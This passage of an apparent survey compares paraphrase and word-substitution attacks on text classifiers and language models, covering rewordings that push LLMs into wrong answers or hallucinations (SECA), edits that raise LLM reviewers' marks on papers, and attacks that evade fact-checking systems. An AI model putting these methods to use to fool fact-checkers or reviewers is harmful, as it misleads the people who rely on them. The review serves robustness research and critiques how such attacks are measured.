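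Bethany and colleagues attacked four fact-checking systems by having GPT-4o rewrite 500 political claims while a second copy of GPT-4o revised the instructions. The attack succeeded 40.3% of the time against Verifact, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, 30.4% against a system built on Qwen2-VL 72B, and 20.0% against Perplexity's Sonar. It succeeded 97.0% of the time against ClaimBuster, an older keyword-matching system for which an answer of "not enough information" counted as an error. Without the second copy, the attack still succeeded 35.9%, 20.1% and 14.6% of the time against the three newer systems, so most of its effect comes from rewriting whole claims.

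Four older attacks that change words or characters, including TextFooler, reached at most 3.9% on those three systems. These attacks need confidence scores, so Bethany and colleagues had to run them against a substitute classifier and then test the resulting texts on the three systems. The gap is therefore larger than it would be if the attacks had used the systems' own scores.

### When a model judges its own paraphrases

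In the last two attacks, the same model rewrites the text and checks whether the meaning is preserved. If it misinterprets a sentence when rewriting it, it is likely to make the same mistake when checking. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They added two similarity scores from other models and set the thresholds using three people's judgements of 200 pairs. But those pairs were not outputs of the attack, and no one has checked the successful rewrites by hand.

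The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the original claims and harder to read, and they often added words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues call these changes stylistic, but such words can weaken a claim. A fact-checker could properly rate "the policy might have eliminated jobs" as true and "the policy eliminated jobs" as false. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to simplify each claim and remove ambiguous qualifiers before the Qwen-based system received it, the attack's success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6%.

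Sultana and colleagues read some of their examples and found clearer failures. On spam, a simpler version of their attack often produced short texts with only fragments of the original message, but Llama still gave them high similarity scores. Rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were less aggressive than the originals. In one tweet, the model replaced an insult to a woman with "this person", so a classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may well be correct. In the fake news data, a false statement that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee became a different claim, that he supported it.

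When Llama's rewrites of hate speech were compared with the originals, the average Universal Sentence Encoder cosine was 0.10, while Llama itself rated their similarity at 7.7 out of 10 on average. Sultana and colleagues argue that sentence vectors miss reversals of meaning, as Chiang and Lee also found, while a language model can detect them. In their example, two sentences calling the same project a complete success and a complete failure had a cosine of 0.82, but GPT-4o rated them 1 out of 10. The errors in the rewritten hate speech, however, are lost or softened content rather than reversals of meaning.

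As with back-translation, keeping only the rewrites that change the victim's answer magnifies any weakness in the checker. In an invented example, a checker accepts 100 rewrites, of which 90 are faithful and 10 have changed the correct answer. If the victim errs on 10% of the faithful rewrites and changes its answer on 80% of the others, the search reports 9 real errors and 8 false ones, so nearly half of the successes are invalid. Repeated feedback makes this worse because the attacker learns which rewrites the checker accepts. Sultana and colleagues report that their attack sometimes added fictional scenarios to fake news and that the rewrites still received high similarity scores.

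### Rewording test questions

When a large language model is the target, its sensitivity to wording can be measured in two ways. The average effect is the change in accuracy when every question is reworded, with the rewordings chosen without looking at the model's answers. The worst case is the share of questions on which at least one of many rewordings causes an error. The two can differ greatly. If a model answers each of ten rewordings correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, its average accuracy is 95%, but it gets all ten right on only about 60% of the questions.

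Studies that paraphrase standard tests measure the average effect of rewording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that, on every benchmark it uses, most models score lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. No single set of paraphrases was consistently easier or harder than the others, which suggests that the drop does not come from a few bad rewordings.

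One possible reason is that the models saw the original questions during training. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested this idea on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with ARC, a set of science questions. Both models lost accuracy when the questions were paraphrased. Memorisation could explain this, but so could a general dependence on wording. If memorisation were the main cause, older tests should show larger drops, since models have had more chance to see them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found a tendency in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

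*RoParQ* (2025) lies between the two measures. It paraphrases questions from four benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU, but keeps only those that a judge model answered correctly in some wordings and not in others, so a model's score on it overstates how often rewording matters on ordinary questions. It is better suited to comparing models. Larger models were generally more consistent across wordings, though none was fully consistent.

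### SECA and the search for the worst case

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, search for the worst case. Their method looks for equivalent rewordings of multiple-choice questions that lead a model to choose a wrong option and defend it with a false explanation. Let x₀ be the original question, x a rewording and y* the wrong option that the model finds most likely. SECA looks for the x that maximises

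log P(y* | x), subject to x being equivalent to x₀

In each round of the search, GPT-4.1-nano proposes several rewordings of each current candidate. SECA keeps those that make the wrong option more probable than the best rewording so far does, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, checks them for equivalence. A rewording passes only if each version implies the other, nothing essential is added or missing, the meaning is the same and the correct answer is unchanged. The checker also receives the correct answer to make this easier. The most damaging candidates go into the next round.

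In one example, the original question asks for the value of p in 24 = 2p, and the model answered 12. When the question was reworded as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the model chose 8 and supported it with a series of false equations.

Liang and colleagues used 347 MMLU questions on which all the victim models favoured the correct option. They sampled up to 30 responses to each question and counted a success if at least one response both chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation. They applied the same test to the original wording.

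| Victim | Original question | SECA's rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The column for the original questions matters because much of the Llama models' apparent weakness is unrelated to rewording. Thirty tries can also turn a small change in reliability into a large change in the success rate. A model that errs on 2% of its responses has a 45% chance of at least one error in 30, and the chance rises to 81% if the error rate rises to 5.4%.

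The other victim models were Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 2 13B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. They erred on the original questions less than 10% of the time in most subjects, and SECA typically raised the error rate by at least 20 percentage points. It had less effect in subjects such as law and philosophy, where the questions mostly test recall. The successful rewordings tended to be longer than the originals and to use more varied vocabulary.

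SECA reports almost no equivalence errors, but it measures them with the same checker that filtered the rewordings, so this result was almost guaranteed. In a comparison with two human annotators, the checker accepted every pair that the humans accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the pairs the checker accepted, and the other rejected 32%. Some of SECA's successful attacks therefore probably changed the meaning of the question.

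### Rewording questions about a passage

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applies SECA and several other searches to models that must answer from a supplied passage. The searches change only the question. A response counts as wrong if the passage does not support it, or if the model declines to answer when the passage contains the answer.

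Companies do not always reveal how probable each answer was, so for the closed models a judge model scores each reply for faithfulness, and the search keeps the rewording with the worst score. The victim models always produced their most probable next word, which is less random than SECA's 30 samples. The table shows how often SECA turned a faithful answer into an unfaithful one, on samples of at most 100 questions.

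| Victim | Financial filings | General topics | Passages with false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

The passages in the last column deliberately contradict common knowledge, so an answer based on world knowledge counts as wrong. The first two columns are closer to ordinary use.

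Sharma and colleagues also attacked five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A word substitution attack that takes synonyms from BERT succeeded on at most 10.7% of the questions in any test, while SECA succeeded on 14.6% to 60.7%. Both attacks pushed the models towards saying they could not answer, and more than half of SECA's successes on these models involved a refusal or hedge.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was also one of the models attacked, judged equivalence. Two people checked 150 examples, and their agreement with it was 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That agreement is substantial, but the selection effect described above is still possible.

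Several of the printed examples appear to change the question. One original asks for the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake, and the rewording asks for the "leading theory". According to the passage, scientists first suspected one fault and later named another, so these are different questions, and MiniMax's reply that it could not answer is defensible. Another original asks who a finance company's competitors are. The rewording asks which companies compete with it, but the passage lists only types of competitor, such as banks and private equity funds.

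Other examples are sound. One question describes farmers who drove away the hawks that were eating their chickens, and asks what would most likely happen next. Based on the passage, Gemini answered that the chickens would have fewer diseases. When the question asked instead for "the most probable subsequent event", Gemini replied that it could not answer.

Larger models were not consistently harder to attack, although among the Llama models the larger ones answered more of the original questions correctly. This is compatible with *RoParQ*, since a model can become more consistent on most rewordings and still fail on the one that a search finds. The attacked models were all fairly small or fast. Because of the cost, Sharma and colleagues left out large models that reason at length before answering, and they leave open whether those models fail in the same way.

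## Word substitution and paraphrase compared on the same tasks

Success rates from separate experiments cannot show whether word substitution or paraphrase makes the better test, because the victim models, texts and query limits differ. A few studies run both kinds of attack on the same tasks, but their results conflict, mainly because they give the attacks unequal numbers of attempts and measure meaning in different ways.

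### One rewrite against many queries

Word substitution does best in *destroR*, the benchmark for Bangla. Its researchers trained five language models on four datasets to label texts, mostly from social media, as positive, negative or neutral. They attacked each model with TextFooler, BAE and three attacks of their own. One translates a sentence into English and back, another uses a paraphrasing model, and the third masks important words and has a multilingual language model fill the gaps.

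Before the attacks, the researchers adversarially trained the models on paraphrases, back-translations or examples from all the attack families. The table shows the share of originally correct predictions that each attack still changed, averaged over the models and datasets.

| Attack | After training on paraphrases | After training on back-translations | After training on all families | Average |
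|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| Paraphrasing model | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| Masked word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The attacks finished in the same order against each of the five models. Replacing words appears to work better than rewriting sentences, except in the case of the masked word swap, which almost never succeeds. It trails BAE by 54 percentage points, although both replace important words with a language model's suggestions. This gap is wider than any in the table between a word attack and a sentence attack. The researchers attribute the swap's poor results to its multilingual model, whose suggestions rarely make usable replacements in Bangla.

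The two sentence attacks also get far fewer attempts. Each produces one rewrite, sends it to the victim model and stops, whatever the answer. Some back-translations were identical to the original, which wasted the only attempt. TextFooler and BAE use about one query per word to rank the words, then try replacements until one changes the answer. The comparison varies both the kind of edit and the amount of searching, so it cannot show which caused the gap.

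Searching alone can produce a gap of this size. When Jin and colleagues picked the words to replace at random instead of ranking them, TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to about 21%, close to the rate for back-translation in Bangla. More attempts would help the sentence attacks too. If every paraphrase had an independent 15.3% chance of changing the answer, at least one of five would succeed 56% of the time, slightly more often than BAE. The real gain would be smaller, because a sentence that withstands one paraphrase is more likely to withstand the next. The researchers propose, as future work, sampling several paraphrases and keeping the most damaging one.

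The choice of training method explains little of how the attacks ranked. Two of the three methods prepared the models only for rewritten sentences, which might have favoured the word attacks, but the attacks ranked in the same order after training on all the attack families.

*destroR* also does not show how many of the successful attacks caused real errors. The researchers required a cosine of at least 0.7 between sentence vectors from LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, but they warn that LaBSE can overrate the similarity of very short Bangla texts. No annotators checked the meaning or the labels, and the researchers point out one successful paraphrase that changed the meaning of the original. BAE's lead needs particular caution because, in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the expected label to only 55.4% of the English reviews that BAE had altered. The *destroR* experiments used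 a single random seed, so the small differences between training methods may be due to chance. The paper also lacks matching results for models without adversarial training.

Paraphrase lost to word substitution when it had one attempt against many. The experiments with TREPAT, which applies a language model's rephrasings, are a fairer test because they limited every attack to 50 queries. Under that limit, whole rephrasings changed BERT's answer more often than BERT-Attack did on all four tasks. Przybyła and colleagues report that the rephrasings also needed fewer queries, averaging 26 against 40 on propaganda and 25 against 47 on fact-checking.

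### What a similarity score rewards

Word substitution also tends to score better on automatic measures of meaning. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked four language models acting as reviewers of scientific papers, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model read a paper, wrote a review and marked the paper out of ten on eight points, such as originality and clarity. The attacks altered the paper to raise its marks.

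A paper has too many words to test them all, so the researchers first had the model review the original paper. They then edited only the passages whose wording reappeared in the review. They used TextFooler and BERT-Attack to replace words, two other attacks to alter characters, and Qi and colleagues' style-transfer attack to turn whole sentences into biblical English.

On a set of 523 papers, TextFooler succeeded 85% to 92% of the time, BERT-Attack 71% to 90%, and style transfer 82% to 92%, depending on the model. Style transfer needed 25 to 32 queries per paper, about half as many as the word attacks did.

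These success rates are weak evidence about the effect of the kind of edit, because an attack succeeds easily: the total of the eight marks only has to rise by one point. The models' answers vary somewhat between runs, so an unchanged paper may gain a point when the model reads it again. If this happened a hypothetical 10% of the time, submitting the same paper 25 times would produce at least one "success" in 93% of cases. Lin and colleagues report no control with unchanged papers, and adding stray punctuation marks succeeded 77% to 87% of the time.

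The attacks differ in their similarity scores, which the researchers calculated by comparing each altered sentence with its original using BERTScore. BERTScore pairs every word in one text with the word in the other text whose vector is most similar, then averages the similarities.

| Attack | Characters changed, relative to sentence length | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8% | 0.989 |
| BERT-Attack | 14% | 0.983 |
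| Style transfer | 131% | 0.856 |

The examples Lin and colleagues give don't seem to fit their conclusion that most of the edits are faithful and that style transfer is the exception, though it still keeps a reasonable share of the meaning. One original sentence describes using a model "for implicit relation discovery in one-shot learning tasks" (one-shot learning is learning from a single example). BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit", so the sentence now describes finding the opposite kind of relation. TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon". The style-transfer version added "a variety of" before the name of a component and left the rest almost intact. It is the most faithful of the three, but it also changes much less than the average style rewrite.

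Scoring by shared words gives the wrong result in such cases. BERT-Attack's version reverses the meaning of the quoted phrase but keeps seven of its eight words, so it would score 0.875. A faithful paraphrase, "to find unstated connections from a single example", keeps none of them and would score 0.

BERTScore is less crude, because it can give partial credit for "unstated" in place of "implicit". But it also gives credit for "explicit", which appears in much the same contexts. Averaging over the sentence then shrinks the remaining difference. The full sentence has 20 words, so even if the replacement scored zero and the other 19 words matched perfectly, the average would be 0.95, well above the 0.856 for style transfer. A single substitution in a sentence of that length can't score much below 0.95, however much it changes the meaning.

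Low scores are just as uninformative. Lin and colleagues also used BERTScore to compare reviews written by people. Two reviews of the same paper averaged 0.840, and two reviews of different papers averaged 0.847. Reviews are longer than sentences and share a professional vocabulary, so this is not an exact baseline for the attacks. But because BERTScore did not distinguish reviews of the same paper from reviews of different papers, a score of 0.856 is little evidence that a text has kept or lost its meaning.

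Lin and colleagues also asked 31 graduate students to detect the attacks instead of judging the meaning. Shown an original paper and an altered one, the students identified BERT-Attack's version 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the style-transfer version 73% of the time. When told that a paper contained BERT-Attack's edits, they found the altered paragraph in only 8% of cases. Lin and colleagues take BERT-Attack's low detection rates as a sign that its synonyms preserve the meaning, but a reader has no reason to suspect a natural phrase like "explicit relation discovery". By Morris and colleagues' criteria, that edit satisfies the constraint on suspicion but violates the one on meaning.

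### When people reverse the ranking

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition that shows how far automatic scores can mislead. Six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation, across five tasks. The victim models were BERT, RoBERTa (which the organisers had adversarially trained on BERT-Attack's examples) and an older neural network. The official score, which the TREPAT study also used, was the product of success, BLEURT and character similarity.

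The organisers then checked by hand whether examples kept their meaning in the hardest case for word substitution, fact-checking with the RoBERTa victim. They drew 100 successful examples from each team. One participant and one organiser compared each example with its original and marked it as keeping its meaning, changing its meaning or making no sense. A third person settled disagreements. The first two judges agreed moderately well, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

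The table lists their verdicts beside the automatic results for the same task and victim model. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that kept their meaning.

| Team | Main edits | Success | BLEURT | Kept the meaning | Estimated valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replaced words | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
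| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Replaced, inserted or merged words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Replaced or deleted words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners took the first two places in the official ranking, which covered all the tasks and victim models, but they came last in the human check. TextTrojaners' texts had higher BLEURT scores than MMU_NLP's, although the judges accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' texts and 96% of MMU_NLP's.

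TextTrojaners' method is BeamAttack, by Fazla and colleagues. The judges found that 63% of its examples changed the meaning and 30% made no sense. The researchers suspect that it chose replacements only by how well they fit the context, which can allow antonyms, and that deleting words broke the grammar.

Such faults matter more in fact-checking. Przybyła and colleagues note that changing 1990 to 1991 is enough to alter a claim, and that OpenFact's attack often changed times and places. The same edit in a film review would not change the sentiment. The 7% to 14% therefore shows how badly word substitution can do on texts where small details matter, and the rate for sentiment would probably be higher.

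The human check gives no direct evidence about paraphrase, because no team submitted paraphrases as its main method. The attacks that preserved meaning mostly altered characters and kept the words readable. TurQUaz tried paraphrasing the texts with Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, but this did not beat its search over character changes. That result is weak evidence against paraphrase, since the official score penalises any text whose characters differ from the original. If both fooled the classifier, a rewrite with a BLEURT score of 0.8 and a character similarity of 0.5 would earn 0.4, while a word swap with the same BLEURT score and a character similarity of 0.97 would earn 0.78.

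The most direct human comparison of word substitution and paraphrase is still the one made for TREPAT. Two linguists judged that TREPAT's rephrasings preserved the original meaning better than word substitutions did on all four tasks.

### What survives a common filter

*Adversarial GLUE* put both kinds of attack through one selection process. Wang and colleagues applied them to sentiment classification, duplicate-question detection and three inference tasks. Each example first had to fool three models, not just the one it was made for. A second filter removed word-attack examples with more than 15% of their words changed, and kept the sentence-attack examples with the highest BERTScore. At least four of five annotators then had to agree on the original label.

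The table gives unweighted averages over the five tasks. T3 uses the victim model's gradients to alter a vector that represents the whole sentence, and TextBugger works mainly by misspelling words. The last column shows how much annotators agreed before the human filter, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Attack | Edit | Fooled the model | Share of these discarded | Fooled the model and passed | Annotator agreement |
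|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 69.6% | 94.0% | 4.7% | 0.22 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 56.2% | 94.4% | 3.1% | 0.24 |
| SCPN | Sentence structure | 70.7% | 92.6% | 5.5% | 0.27 |
| T3 | Sentence vector | 85.2% | 93.4% | 6.0% | 0.23 |
| TextBugger | Misspellings | 76.8% | 89.6% | 7.9% | 0.43 |

SCPN, which rewrites sentences to fit a parse template, does slightly better than the two word substitution attacks, but not consistently. On the inference task MNLI, 92.3% of SCPN's examples were discarded, compared with 97.6% of TextFooler's, so about three times as large a share of SCPN's survived. On RTE, another inference task, TextFooler did a little better. Misspellings did best overall, presumably because readers can still recognise the intended word.

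*Adversarial GLUE* also includes hand-written rules that rewrite a sentence without changing what it logically implies. These rules fooled the models only 2.1% of the time on average, so their discard rates, which range from 60% to 100%, are based on few examples.

The discard rates include examples that were removed for reasons other than a change in meaning. Wang and colleagues report in their more detailed account that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because these failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. A faithful rewrite that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa would be discarded at this stage. Of the examples that reached people, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because they chose a different label. About 30% to 50% therefore passed, so Wang and colleagues are wrong to say in their summary that around 90% of the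 examples changed the meaning or misled annotators.

The filters also differed between the two kinds of attack. Sentence attacks were filtered with BERTScore, which gives higher scores to rewrites that keep most of the original wording. A faithful paraphrase was therefore less likely to reach an annotator if it changed much of the wording.

The finished benchmark allows a more useful comparison because all its word substitutions and rewritten sentences have passed the human check, and no attack can query a model repeatedly to find a new weakness. Wang and colleagues tested six language models on it. All six were less accurate on the sentence attacks, which pool SCPN, T3 and the rules, than on BERT-Attack's examples, and four were also less accurate on them than on TextFooler's. DeBERTa, the best model overall, scored 57.4% on the sentence attacks, 65.1% on TextFooler's examples and 68.0%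 on BERT-Attack's. BERT scored between 42% and 45% on all three.

Once people have removed most of the bad examples, rewritten sentences are therefore at least as hard for these models as sentences with replaced words, and usually harder. This evidence is limited because the attacks succeeded on different original texts and T3's output is not strictly paraphrase. Some wrong labels also remained, such as the one on the altered question about learning martial arts at 24.

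### The case for concentrating on words

Zhu and colleagues take the opposite view in *RTD-Guard* (March 2026). They argue that attacks that rewrite whole sentences have low success rates and preserve meaning poorly, while word-level attacks best combine success, stealth and faithfulness. They use this to justify testing their defence only against word substitution.

Much of the older evidence agrees with them. SCPN forces many sentences into structures that do not suit them, and searches in a latent space can turn a sentence about a man walking his dog into one about a man winning a race. In Qi and colleagues' study, people thought fewer than half of the successful style rewrites kept the original sentiment. The results in *destroR* also fit the claim about success rates, as long as a sentence attack has only one attempt.

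The two papers that Zhu and colleagues cite for the claim are much weaker support. They are *Universal adversarial attacks on text classifiers* (Behjati and colleagues, 2019) and *Universal adversarial attacks with natural triggers for text classification* (Song and colleagues, 2021). A universal attack looks for one sequence of words that causes errors when added to many different inputs. It does not paraphrase the input, so its success rate does not measure how well paraphrase works. Both papers also predate the use of large language models to rephrase text. *RTD-Guard* itself contains no experiments with sentence attacks.

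The defence's method also casts doubt on the claim that word substitution is stealthy. It relies on ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model had inserted into ordinary text. The defence masks the five words or word pieces that ELECTRA rates most suspicious, then queries the victim model with the text before and after masking. It flags the input as an attack if the victim's confidence in its first answer shifts by more than about 0.3.

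This works very well against word substitution. On news reports, with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts, it caught 97.5% of TextFooler's examples and all of those from TFAdjusted, the stricter version. ELECTRA had no special training for the task, so the replaced words must often be out of place in ways a language model can detect. A person would likely notice some of them too, such as the change from "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in one of the printed examples.

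A fluent paraphrase may contain no such word, since every part was written to fit the rest. Masking five words might still disturb the victim model's answer, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Which attacks the defence has to withstand therefore depends on their claim that sentence attacks matter less, and the evidence for that claim comes from work on a different kind of attack.

### The figures side by side

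Human studies of single attacks do not fill the gaps because they measure different things. The TextFooler ratings are about meaning, the 77.1% for SCPN is about labels, and the study of SEAs (adversaries made by back-translation) counts only rewrites that people accepted.

The table brings the main figures together. Success rates and query counts are comparable only within a study. An asterisk marks figures that are not comparable even there, or that have no partner in the same study:

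- In *destroR*, the word attacks had many queries and the sentence attacks one.
- In the study of reviewers, a success may reflect random variation in the marks.
- In the TREPAT study, the preferences cover four victims, and the rival was the best word attack for each, not always BERT-Attack.
- The last three rows come from separate studies with different tasks, victims and questions.

| Study | Method | Edit | Success | Human validity | Queries per text |
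|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *destroR* | BAE | Words | 54.2%* | Not tested | Many |
| *destroR* | TextFooler | Words | 32.1%* | Not tested | Many |
| *destroR* | Back-translation | Sentence | 21.5%* | Not tested | 1 |
| *destroR* | Paraphrasing model | Sentence | 15.3%* | Not tested | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | TextFooler | Words | 89%* | Not tested for meaning | 47 |
| Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Style transfer | Sentence | 89%* | Not tested for meaning | 25 |
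| InCrediblAE, fact-checking, RoBERTa | BeamAttack | Words | 100% | 7% kept the meaning | 499 |
| InCrediblAE, fact-checking, RoBERTa | SINAI | Characters | 50% | 99% kept the meaning | 43 |
| Wang and colleagues, five tasks | TextFooler | Words | 69.6% | Agreement on labels 0.22 | Not given |
| Wang and colleagues, five tasks | SCPN | Sentence | 70.7% | Agreement on labels 0.27 | Not given |
| TREPAT study, fact-checking, BERT | BERT-Attack | Words | 30.9% | Preferred for meaning in 34% of clear choices* | 47 |
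| TREPAT study, fact-checking, BERT | TREPAT, separate edits | Words and phrases | 44.4% | Preferred for meaning in 66% of clear choices* | 34 |
| Morris and colleagues, short film reviews | TextFooler | Words | 86.6%* | Meaning rated 3.37 out of 5* | Not given |
| Iyyer and colleagues, film reviews | SCPN | Sentence | 41.8% of all texts* | 77.1% kept the label* | Up to 10 |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, picture questions | SEAs | Sentence | 36%* | Counted only if rated at least 4 out of 5* | Not given |
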